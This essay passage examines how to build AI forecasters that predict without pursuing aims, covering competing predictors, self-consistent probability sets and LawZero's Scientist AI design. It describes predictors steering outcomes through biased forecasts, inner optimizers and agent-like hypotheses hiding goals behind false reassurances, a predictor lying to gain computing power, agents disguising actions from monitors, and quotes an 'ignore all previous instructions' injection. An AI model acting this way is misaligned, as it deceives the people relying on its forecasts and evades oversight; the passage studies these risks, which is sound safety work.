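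Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed letting the predictor choose the action and rewarding it according to how good the outcome is. This can identify the best action, but someone has to specify what makes an outcome good. The system would also be an optimizer by the relabelling test, because changing that specification would change its choice.

### Predictors that compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and score each against the others. With two predictors and the Brier score, each one's score is its rival's loss minus its own loss, so whatever one gains the other loses. In the simplest version, the operators judge each plan by the most favourable forecast that either predictor gives for it. For the two repair plans, the expected scores are:

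| First predictor's forecasts | Second predictor's forecasts | Plan chosen | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.1 | A 0.6, B 0.1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 | A 0.05, B 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| A 0.6, B 0.1 | A 0.05, B 0.1 | A | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| A 0.6, B 0.1 | A 0.6, B 0.9 | B | +0.64 | −0.64 |

If both predictors understate A, the operators choose the more predictable plan, but this lowers both losses equally, so neither score improves. Either predictor could then gain 0.30 by predicting A accurately. Overstating B doesn't help either, because the operators then adopt B and its result shows that the prediction was too high.

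Hudson proves that this holds for any number of actions and outcomes. In every equilibrium, where no predictor could do better by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this for every set of preferences a decision-maker might have, and concludes that such an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

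The method can handle long lists of options. The operators split the list in half, ask what would follow from continuing the search in each half, and keep the half with the better predicted outcome. Narrowing 1,000 possible repair plans to one this way takes about ten comparisons.

It doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the plans the operators reject. Both predictors could wrongly give B a 0.02 chance of success, and the operators would still be right to choose A and would not discover the error. This would matter if another grid later relied on the forecast for B. Hudson shows that decision-makers can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing at random among only those they find acceptable.

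The proofs also assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose one of them knows nothing and always reports 0.5, which gives it a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, and the operators average the two forecasts for each plan. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 0.55 for A and 0.3 for B, so the operators choose A and the predictor scores 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If it instead reports 0.05 for A, that plan's average falls to 0.275, the operators choose B, and the predictor scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so it again has an incentive to steer.

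Two copies of the same model would have the same information. But a sophisticated model might infer that its copy will always give the same answers. Both copies will score zero whatever they answer, so neither gains anything by answering honestly.

Hudson's toy experiments used a single model in two ways. In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the model. Both versions kept their accuracy across all eight actions in an environment that rewarded steering.

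Hudson then took models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition between the slightly different predictions reduced steering more, and faster, than just ending the reward for it. The frozen copy worked about as well as ending the reward. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate prediction gains when the decision-maker takes the action it describes. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors or first trained the model on historical data. But the competing predictions came from the same network, so the experiments provide little evidence about predictors that have very different information.

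### Reporting a set of probabilities

Conditional forecasts suit operators who control the response to a warning, but they are less practical when thousands of investors or depositors each react in their own way. Heitzig accepts that a forecast will influence such people, since they consult it to be informed. He worries that any of several forecasts may come true if announced, in which case the predictor's choice among them determines what happens.

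Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, the startup gets little money or effort and its true chance is 0.1. If the oracle announces 0.9, the startup attracts support and its true chance is 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also match the true chance, but it is unstable, like the forecast of 0.5 in the earlier bank run. The founder's question gives no reason to prefer any of these numbers, so Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities.

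The oracle's set must do more than contain the true chance as it stands after the set is published. The full range from 0 to 1 always contains that chance but gives the founder no information. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} would each contain it if published, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. Readers may also narrow a set themselves. An investor who hears "0.1 to 0.9" might believe 0.9 and act on that.

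Heitzig therefore requires a set C to satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the true chance of success if readers take the set C′ as their answer. In words, C must contain the result of every way of narrowing it, and nothing else. One way of narrowing C is to leave nothing in it, which Heitzig treats as the oracle declining to answer.

The oracle builds the smallest such set by a fixed procedure that leaves it no choices. It starts with the chance of success if it declines to answer. It then works out the chance of success if readers believed each possible part of the set so far, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. This can take infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also adds any number that the results get arbitrarily close to. Because enlarging the set can only add results, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists, called the least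 fixed point.

The calculation is much simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Heitzig assumes that a higher announcement never lowers the true chance, that the reaction has no sudden jumps, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. The oracle then needs to follow only one number at a time. His formula for how the startup responds to a single announced probability is

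g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

The baseline is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would make the true chance 0.31, and announcing 0.31 would make it 0.23. Repeating this step gives 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, approaching 0.1, so the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. If an investor believes 0.3, the true chance becomes 0.22, which is still inside the interval.

The founder loses a good deal of precision. She can't tell from the interval whether 0.15 is more likely than 0.35, so if she would continue only with at least a 0.25 chance of success, she still doesn't know what to do. The interval also leaves out the two optimistic forecasts, though either would be correct if announced. Heitzig defends this omission by arguing that someone who started from the baseline and kept asking would never reach them. His alternative "even-handed" version includes every correct single forecast, but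 here it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use. When readers don't react to the forecast, the smallest set shrinks to one ordinary probability, so precision suffers only where the forecast has influence.

If the answer isn't restricted to intervals, it can be hard to use. In one version of the example, ambiguity unsettles the founder and moves the outcome back towards 0.4. The smallest set is then the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered isolated points above it.

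The interval also depends heavily on the baseline, which is the startup's chance of success without any forecast. A baseline of 0.79 gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives one from 0.81 to 0.9. A small bias in the oracle's estimate of the baseline can therefore still change the answer, even when the oracle can't choose between answers.

The oracle must also estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcome of each hypothetical answer, with separate software to search for the smallest set. But people react only to the published answer, and he leaves open how to estimate the outcomes of the others. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why ordinary records may not be enough. If a lender's model always makes the same prediction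 for the same kind of borrower, and a bad prediction means a higher interest rate, the records can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of being that kind of borrower.

They show that the lender can separate the two if the predictions are recorded and either contain some randomness or, in some cases, take only a few discrete values. A guardian could add randomness by publishing slightly altered forecasts, though this would make it somewhat less honest. Heitzig's paper proves that the sets exist and works through examples, but it doesn't test a trained model.

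### Influence, reward and choice

These remedies give different results in the bank run, where a published forecast of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 would be correct. Suppose that 60% of the banks will fail if the agency announces nothing. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.6, and when depositors read this, 70% of the banks fail. The oracle was not rewarded for the extra failures, but its forecast caused them. Heitzig's method follows the depositors' reactions from 0.6 to 0.7 and then 0.9, so it reports the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. Publishing that interval would make between 70% and 90% of the banks fail, even though the oracle did not choose it.

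The agency could also ask for two conditional forecasts, one assuming the government guarantees all deposits and one assuming it doesn't. If depositors trust the guarantee, they have little reason to join a bank run, whatever the forecast is. The guarantee then removes most of the forecast's influence on depositors, but not its influence on the government.

| Remedy | Influence of a published forecast | Reward for steering | Choice among correct answers |
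|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unread answers | Remains | Removed, if the scorer is secure | Removed, since an unread answer has no effect on the outcome |
| Conditional forecasts from one predictor | Removed for each fully described action, but remains over which action people take | Remains | Removed for each fully described action |
| Conditional forecasts with joint scoring | As with one predictor | Removed, if the predictors have the same information | As with one predictor |
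| Smallest self-consistent set | Remains | Depends on how developers train the network behind it | Removed by a fixed rule |

People want a guardian's forecasts to influence what they do, so removing the reward for steering matters more than removing all influence. For the trading contract, conditional forecasts with joint scoring fit best, because the operators control the decision and need to know both the risk of signing and the risk of refusing. But joint scoring can't happen until there is a result, which could take up to twenty years.

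## Training that ignores the effects of predictions

LawZero plans to train its Scientist AI on a fixed body of past evidence and never reward it for anything that happens after it gives an answer. Unlike joint scoring, this method doesn't require waiting for a forecast's outcome. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous aims of its own. Their proposal is the most detailed current plan for building an AI that has foresight but no aims. LawZero hasn't finished the system, and the paper reports no experiments on one.

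### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models learn by continuing text that people wrote. Fornasiere and colleagues see two problems with this. People write for purposes such as persuading or selling, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how they pursue those purposes. Much of what people write is also false. LawZero's answer is contextualization, which means rewriting the training data so that every record in it is true.

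Suppose the company that sells the power-trading system claims in a brochure that the system can't cause a blackout. The claim may be false, but the company certainly made it, so the rewritten data would include a record such as "The company's brochure of March 2026 stated that the system cannot cause a blackout." LawZero calls this a communication act. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the output of programs that somebody has run go into the data as plain facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, labelled with its source, place of publication and date.

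Whether the system really can cause a blackout is then a latent variable, which the predictor has to infer because the data don't record it directly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for each record. When somebody has made a claim, one of the explanations must be that the claim is true. Another might be that the company wants to sell its product.

For example, suppose the predictor starts with even odds that the system is safe. The company would publish its brochure with probability 0.95 if the system were safe and 0.90 if it weren't, so the brochure raises the chance that the system is safe only to 51%. An independent inspector then approves the system. The inspector passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so the approval raises the chance to 81%. If a thousand websites copy the brochure, the predictor learns that websites copy brochures, but it learns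 almost nothing about the system. A model trained to continue the raw text, however, would become more likely to repeat the company's claim.

After training, the operators phrase their question in the form used only for facts in the training data. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" This avoids the problem with the report dated 2046, because the model can answer whether a blackout will happen without imagining an author.

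LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that contextualization also keeps the predictor from imitating deceptive or self-preserving behaviour described in its data. Contextualization turns a story about a scheming AI into a record that somebody wrote the story. If a document contains a hidden command to ignore all previous instructions, the predictor learns only that somebody wrote those words.

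### A fixed target for training

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. LawZero would start with a prior over causal models of the world, giving more weight to models with shorter descriptions, and update it on a dataset that stays fixed during training. An objective J measures how far the predictor Q is from this posterior. J is zero if Q gives the posterior probability for every question, and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a system this large, so training can only approach it. Bengio and colleagues specify the requirements for J but don't give a complete training algorithm.

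The predictor can answer a question directly or use the Explainer. For a question about blackouts, the Explainer might propose statements about future heatwaves and about how many engineers will have retired. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over the possibilities. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral. It may offer misleading arguments, as long as the predictor judges them neutrally.

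Training begins with a randomly initialized network, not an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a network has no coherent goals, and they argue that the target has none either. The risk is that the network develops a goal partway through training.

### Published forecasts as interventions

A guardian's own forecasts will affect the grid, so its world model has to include them. LawZero's design treats a published forecast as an intervention, written do(a), as in the definition of an optimizer.

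If a reliable agency announces a 0.9 chance that a particular bank will fail, it may have discovered a fraud. Under the intervention do(announce 0.9), the announcement is not evidence of fraud, and the predictor only has to work out how depositors will react to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require such an intervention to change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

For the banks whose failure rate is 0.2 + 0.6p, the predictor should output 0.74 for an announcement of 0.9, and 0.5 for an announcement of 0.5. Each announcement has one correct output, so the predictor never has to choose which number to announce. The scaffold chooses the number, using explicit rules that people can audit.

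The predictor still has to learn how people react. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical announcements accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the data. This might teach the predictor what an intervention is, but it would reveal little about how investors would respond to a never-before-published warning about their own grid.

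### No reward from results

The central training rule forbids any signal that rewards, ranks or selects a predictor for effects that its answers have had or that developers expect them to have. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who also wants to predict the results correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. If his accuracy were measured only on matches that had finished before he made any predictions, playing badly would not improve it.

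The rule also covers the choice between checkpoints, which are copies of the network that developers save during training. In the earlier example with three versions of a guardian, a developer who selected for fewer blackouts kept the version that overstated the risk. Under LawZero's rule, the developer can compare the versions only on the fixed dataset, and can't even choose a version for the accuracy of its live forecasts.

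In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warned that a system might work out that a biased forecast would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its errors later. Training must therefore not reward expected future accuracy either. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't store a plan from one answer to the next.

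The rule applies to what developers do during a training run. It doesn't stop officials from renewing the contract of whichever guardian gave them the forecasts they liked most.

### Shuffling possible futures

Training could favour some outcomes even if nobody wrote a reward for them. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, consequence invariance, by imagining a list of every possible course the world could take. A shuffle, written σ, rearranges this list. It must leave the past unchanged, and it may exchange futures only if the prior gives them the same probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

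Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where y is the event in question, x is the information supplied with the question, and σy and σx are what they become after the shuffle.

Suppose that a month after the guardian goes into service, a fair coin toss will decide whether the north or the south of the grid gets a new reserve plant. A shuffle can swap each future in which the north wins with a matching one in which the south wins, so an invariant predictor must give each region a probability of 0.5. If it reported 0.6 for the north, perhaps to attract investors there, it would violate the rule.

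The same test applies to training. An objective is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), meaning it gives a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score. An objective with a bonus for predictors that help the north get the plant would fail, because the shuffle would transfer the bonus to predictors that help the south. The training process is invariant if its updates also treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

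Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, because a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the past data. A partly trained network is almost certainly not invariant, since its random errors will be larger for some outcomes than for others. The researchers therefore require only the training process and its objective to be invariant.

The property is hard to check from outside. To catch a violation, a tester would have to find a shuffle that moves the events in question while preserving the logic of the whole world. Exchanging "blackout" with "no blackout" usually isn't a valid shuffle, because the two don't have matching causes and probabilities. The property also doesn't constrain forecasts of events that the past already determines. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 passes the test, so passing it is not evidence of accuracy.

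### A random walk that the predictor can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a point that repeatedly moves one step left or right along a number line. Before each step, the predictor announces the chance that the point will move right. Any announcement from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes the true chance, while a lower one makes the true chance 0.25 and a higher one makes it 0.75. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, so the predictor could steer the point without making a false forecast.

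The relevant shuffle swaps left and right. Let b(z) be the push at position z, which is the announced chance of moving right minus 0.5. An invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z),

so its push at any position is the mirror image of its push at the opposite position.

Suppose a predictor steers the point towards 10 by announcing 0.75 whenever the point is to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. The push is then +0.25 at both 4 and −4, which violates the symmetry because the rule requires −0.25 at −4. Any predictor that steers the point from both sides towards a target other than zero also violates it.

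If the target is zero, the predictor announces 0.75 when the point is left of zero, 0.25 when it is right of zero and 0.5 when it is at zero. The push is −0.25 at position 4 and +0.25 at position −4, so the rule holds. But the predictor still steers the point strongly. In the long run, the point spends about 93% of its time within two steps of zero, whereas an unsteered point would usually be dozens of steps away after 10,000 turns. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against a target that the shuffle leaves in place.

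A predictor could also push the point away from zero on both sides. Each step would then be easier to predict, with an expected Brier loss of about 0.19 instead of 0.25, and the mirror rule would still hold. The symmetry in this example therefore doesn't rule out a preference for predictable outcomes, and developers would have to rely on the ban on training from live results.

A second version of the example removes the special position. The point moves around a ring, starting from a position chosen at random after the predictor is deployed. The positions are now interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

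How much the property would protect a real grid depends on how many of the grid's possible futures have interchangeable counterparts that the predictor's language can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. A continent-wide blackout, for example, is so unusual that it is hard to say what its counterpart would be.

### How likely training is to find a dangerous predictor

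Invariant training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, but Bengio argued in his talk that this is extremely unlikely. He used the board game Go as an example. If about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and winning takes about 100 good moves, a random player's chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Causing a catastrophe against people's resistance would similarly take many well-chosen outputs. In the 2026 paper's example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

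Reinforcement learning finds winning Go strategies, however rare they are, because rewards for winning guide the search. Similarly, the rarity of dangerous predictors protects people only if nothing in training favors them. The paper's safety bound therefore has two factors, one for how rare these predictors are at the start of training and one for how much more common training makes them.

A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers at all. This applies even though a safety check can withhold individual answers. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into narrow bands according to their loss J, so that they compare predictors whose answers are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are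 random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The bound is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose at most one random network in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues accept that neither can be computed directly in practice.

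The proof starts with each band, where the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training and grows by a factor of at most C_bad during it. The share in every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell at any point during training, and so is the average across bands. The theorem would be true even if both factors were large, so the safety case depends on the arguments that they are small.

Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so developers can't estimate the dangerous share in the bands that matter most by testing random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands deliberately. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R_shell isn't small, but finding none wouldn't show that it is. They also suggest checking whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients, differs between dangerous predictors and harmless ones with the same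 loss. If so, training might favour the dangerous ones by accident.

The calculations for Go and the chatbot may greatly exaggerate how rare danger is, because they treat errors as independent even though one false belief can cause many of them. If the guardian wrongly concluded that the trading company was trustworthy, it might underestimate the risk in 100 answers, and the chance of all those errors would be closer to 0.01 than to 0.01¹⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their more detailed estimate of rarity could fail if a network can vary in harmful ways without much effect on its loss.

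The argument also applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. But if the posterior probability of a blackout is 0.4, a single report of 0.2 is enough to make the operators sign the trading contract, because it is below their threshold of 0.25.

### What the paper proves

The paper mixes theorems with assumptions and informal arguments. Its main claims have the following status:

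| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model of the world |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if some fixed limit C_bad exists |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved, if the predictor's answers converge to the posterior |
| At least one causal model available to the predictor is correct | Assumed |
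| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to favour an outcome | Assumed |
| A system using the exact posterior would be safe enough over its whole deployment | Assumed |
| The predictor understands factual statements as people mean them | Assumed, with informal support |
| An objective that rewards outcomes can't be consequence-invariant | Argued informally |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |

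The result about confident answers would apply, for instance, to a guardian that put the chance of a blackout below 5% when the posterior probability was above 10%. With enough computation, such errors become rare on the questions people ask. A few unusual questions, such as one about a catastrophe twenty years away, could still get overconfident answers.

The paper also gives a simpler argument that doesn't require C_bad to be small. If the predictor gets close enough to the posterior, and a system using the exact posterior would be safe, then the finished system will be about as safe. This argument doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way, and any real predictor will be one of them.

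LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is somewhat bolder than the paper. In it, LawZero claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but in the paper, competitive accuracy depends on separate premises that nobody has tested. LawZero does add in the press release that the safety case depends on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

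One objection is that training might still produce an inner optimizer, which could predict well most of the time but mislead people about dangers relevant to its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could do serious harm only by underestimating risks in many coordinated answers. Training must include questions about harm, so the objective would penalize those answers, and nothing in training would reward them.

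The reply is weaker for distant harms. Nobody can calculate the posterior, so developers can't check the predictor's answer about 2046 against the right one. LawZero would instead train the predictor to make its probabilities consistent with each other and with the data. Contradictory false answers would raise the loss, but a consistent set of false answers would be harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues expect that it would be difficult to keep such a set consistent across paraphrases and logical consequences, which is plausible but untested.

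The predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio claimed only a partial solution in his talk. He argued that, with enough data and computation, people could trust the predictor when it gives a confident answer of true or false. When it answers "unknown", it may still contain relevant information. He considers this sufficient for safety because people can refuse to act when the answer is uncertain.

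A future blackout isn't yet true or false, so Bengio would ask about its probability instead. For example, the prior and the data mathematically determine whether the posterior probability of a blackout lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The predictor can then be confident about the range even though the blackout remains uncertain.

LawZero also relies on the Explainer to expose hidden reasoning. Its statements feed into the forecast, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should create inconsistencies that training penalizes. But a network might detect a pattern in the grid's behaviour that no sentence describes, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such knowledge could remain hidden.

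When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that latent variables would drift from their ordinary meanings. For instance, the predictor might come to use "blackout" to mean only a blackout that the operators recorded. Its forecasts would look accurate on past data but miss any failure that nobody logged. The paper proposes testing for drift with paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. These tests would catch many errors, but perhaps not one that affected every wording in the same way.

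### Slanted evidence and later training runs

A predictor can match the posterior exactly and still mislead the operators if the prior or the data are slanted. Suppose the trading company hides the simulation that nearly failed. The guardian would then keep its original 10% estimate that the design is fragile, and its forecast of a blackout would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 instead of 0.3, so the operators would sign. The guardian would still be honest in LawZero's sense, because only its prior, its kind of model and its data determined the answer.

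Bengio and colleagues think that selecting data to steer a predictor's later effects would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't analyze deliberate attempts. Hiding one bad test result doesn't seem difficult, although it exploits the guardian's ignorance without giving the guardian an aim.

The bound wouldn't reveal this problem, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the posterior underestimates a risk, a predictor that matches it can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is a separate question.

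The same limit affects Kosoy's worry about agent-like hypotheses, which gain weight by predicting well and then make a false forecast at a crucial moment. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, the posterior would predict the agent's harms, making the system more cautious, and people could discover the explanation by questioning the predictor. The first part of the reply works if the agent is expected to damage the grid. But Kosoy's agent would give a reassuring forecast, such as a 0.01 chance of a blackout, which would lower the posterior, and training towards that posterior would preserve the error.

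LawZero would keep the results of a predictor's forecasts out of the current training run but could add them to the data for the next one. One critic of the 2025 version of the design feared that a predictor could use this to pass information to itself, through effects on the world that later appear in its data. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current run doesn't reward a predictor for influencing future data.

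Treating forecasts as interventions should make these later runs safer than ordinary retraining. In the bank example, the agency announced 0.9 and 74% of the banks failed, then it announced 0.74 and 64.4% failed. Ordinary retraining uses only the latest failure rate. A predictor that also had the agency's announcements could infer that lowering the forecast by 0.16 lowered the failure rate by 0.096, or 0.6 times as much. If the reaction is linear, those two results give f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the correct public forecast would be 0.5. Real depositors react less regularly, and other things change from year to year, so two results would rarely be enough.

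The remaining danger is selection between runs. If developers continued only the designs whose earlier forecasts had led to good results, they would be selecting for consequences even though each run followed the rule. The theorem covers only a single training run, not a series of them.

### Preparing the data and keeping up with agents

LawZero has not published a finished method for contextualization, and the 2026 paper specifies what the process must do without giving an algorithm. A person or program would have to sort an enormous amount of text and decide which records should count as facts. Even an apparently direct measurement, such as a power meter reading, could be wrong because the meter is faulty or the company altered the file. Bengio and colleagues would treat doubtful records as communication acts and have the predictor express more uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an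 attacker might target the sorting process.

Caution about what counts as a fact would leave the predictor with few plain facts about subjects such as politics or business, because almost everything in the data outside mathematics and science would be a communication act. The Explainer is supposed to fill this gap by making the predictor estimate whether each claim is true. The paper acknowledges that testing is needed to find out whether the predictor would then handle factual questions well in those subjects.

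Critics also doubt that Scientist AI could keep up with agents, partly because, as Gwern argues, agents can choose what data to gather. One critic adds that a dangerous agent more intelligent than the predictor monitoring it could probably disguise the purpose of its actions. This objection is the more serious for a guardian, because a warning system is useful only if it can understand the systems it warns about.

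Bengio and colleagues would let people or the scaffold search for information, run tools and pass the results to the predictor. They also argue that Scientist AI can learn at least as much as a language model trained on the same material, because contextualization adds information about sources without removing the text. In principle, its answers could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. They haven't tested whether it can match such a model with the same amount of computation.

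LawZero also has to pay for the attempt. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A cheaper first test, suggested by Bengio and colleagues, would be to train an existing language model further on contextualized data towards LawZero's objective and compare its honesty and accuracy with the original's. The result wouldn't settle how a network trained from scratch would behave.

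*AI Safety* (September 2026) accepts Scientist AI as a useful component but recommends adding different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. In the hidden simulation example, if the operators asked the guardian to check its own forecast of 0.15, it would use the same incomplete data and approve the number. An independent inspector who tested the trading system directly might find the fault.

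## A guardian whose forecasts rank or block actions

LawZero's training rules apply only to the predictor. Its forecasts can protect people only by changing what somebody does, so the operators might publish them as warnings, use them to rank plans, or let software block actions that look too risky. Any of these uses can influence events, even if the predictor isn't optimizing for any outcome.

### Warnings that people heed

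Suppose people respond to a warning of disaster by taking precautions, so that announcing a probability p makes the true chance

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

The only announcement that stays accurate is 0.5, but it isn't the one that protects people best.

| Announced chance of disaster | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
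| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The honest forecast has the lowest loss here, unlike in the example of the banks whose depositors panicked, where it had the highest. A predictor that minimizes its loss will therefore tell the truth. But an honest forecast leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and falsely announcing that disaster is certain would cut that to 20%. A guardian that cared only about preventing the disaster would lie, and no scoring rule for accuracy will make it both honest and as protective as possible.

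Exaggeration works only while people believe it. If the guardian always announces 1, disaster follows in 20% of cases, and readers may start to treat its "1" as meaning 0.2. They then take fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.68. When they notice this and treat "1" as 0.68, it falls to 0.39. The swings get smaller and the chance approaches 0.5, so the exaggerated warning ends up protecting people no better than the honest one. Always announcing 1 also prevents the guardian from warning that one danger is worse than another. But readers need many cases to learn to discount its warnings, and a continent-wide catastrophe may not happen even twice, so the incentive to exaggerate is greatest for the events a guardian exists to prevent.

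An honest warning that people heed can also make the forecaster look wrong, as the Ebola projection did. Suppose the guardian gives an 80% chance of a blackout if nobody acts, and the operators take precautions that cut it to 30%. Beforehand, some officials thought the guardian was equally likely to be right or to be exaggerating a risk that was only ever 2%. If no blackout comes, they should lower the chance that it was right from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.98), or 42%, even though the warning reduced the risk. If the precautions had removed the risk entirely, the officials would have learned almost nothing from the absence of a blackout.

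Politicians face the same difficulty and may spend too little on precautions, because voters can see what a precaution cost but not the disaster it averted. Stating the condition helps, because a forecast of "an 80% chance of a blackout if you close the reserve plants" isn't refuted when the plants stay open and the lights stay on, though it isn't confirmed either. Officials could compare the grid with a similar one that received no warning, but neighbouring grids trade power, so precautions on one affect the other.

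### Choosing the best of many plans

Software could instead ask the guardian to forecast the results of many plans, then carry out the plan with the best forecast. Choosing one plan from 1,024 applies 10 bits of selection, equivalent to halving the list 10 times. As in the chess program, the goal is in the code that picks the plan, and the guardian only makes the forecasts.

Choosing the plan with the lowest forecast also favours plans whose outages the guardian underestimates. Suppose each of the 1,024 plans would leave the grid with 100 hours of outages over twenty years, and the guardian's forecasts are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 hours. On average, the lowest of the 1,024 forecasts is about 3.2 standard deviations too low, so the software picks a plan with a forecast of about 68 hours. The operators adopt it expecting to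 save 32 hours, but it saves none.

Ranking is still useful when the plans differ in quality. If their true outages also vary with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the top-ranked plan looks about 46 hours better than average, and about half of that advantage is real. A forecaster given both standard deviations could halve each plan's predicted difference from the average in advance, and the top-ranked plan's forecast would then be right on average. An exact Bayesian posterior makes this correction automatically if its prior is right, but a network that only approximates the posterior adds errors that the correction doesn't cover. Errors that affect every plan equally, such as a mistaken forecast of demand, don't change the ranking.

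### Whether the danger lies in the agent or the search

Some researchers think searching for plans that work is dangerous even if the forecasts are accurate. In a 2021 debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that developers might build AIs that understand the world better than people do but are much less agentic. He thought systems trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world. He also thought that solving hard problems means searching for options that lead to high-scoring results, whatever the designers call the task.

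Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to explain Yudkowsky's side through a fictionalized conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth. In the dialogue, Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Even before any agent chooses a plan or acts on one, most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, since a plan that respects human values has to meet many more conditions than one that merely works. An honest oracle asked for a plan could therefore return a dangerous one. Wentworth says the problem comes from the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly attribute it to the AI that decides.

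Raemon doubts that people who read the proposals to screen out harmful ones could always recognize them, and expects that they would have to read a great many to find a good one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one working plan in a million is harmless, and reviewers reject 99.9% of the harmful ones. Out of a million plans, about 1,000 harmful ones would pass the review along with the harmless one.

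Ngo answered in the first comment by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form but clearly fails for chess, where programs search for winning moves without seizing power. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be more like that than like chess. People need a lot of agency to do medical research, but evolution didn't adapt them for abstract thinking, which is why machines beat them at chess so easily. A system with less agency than a person might beat them at medicine too.

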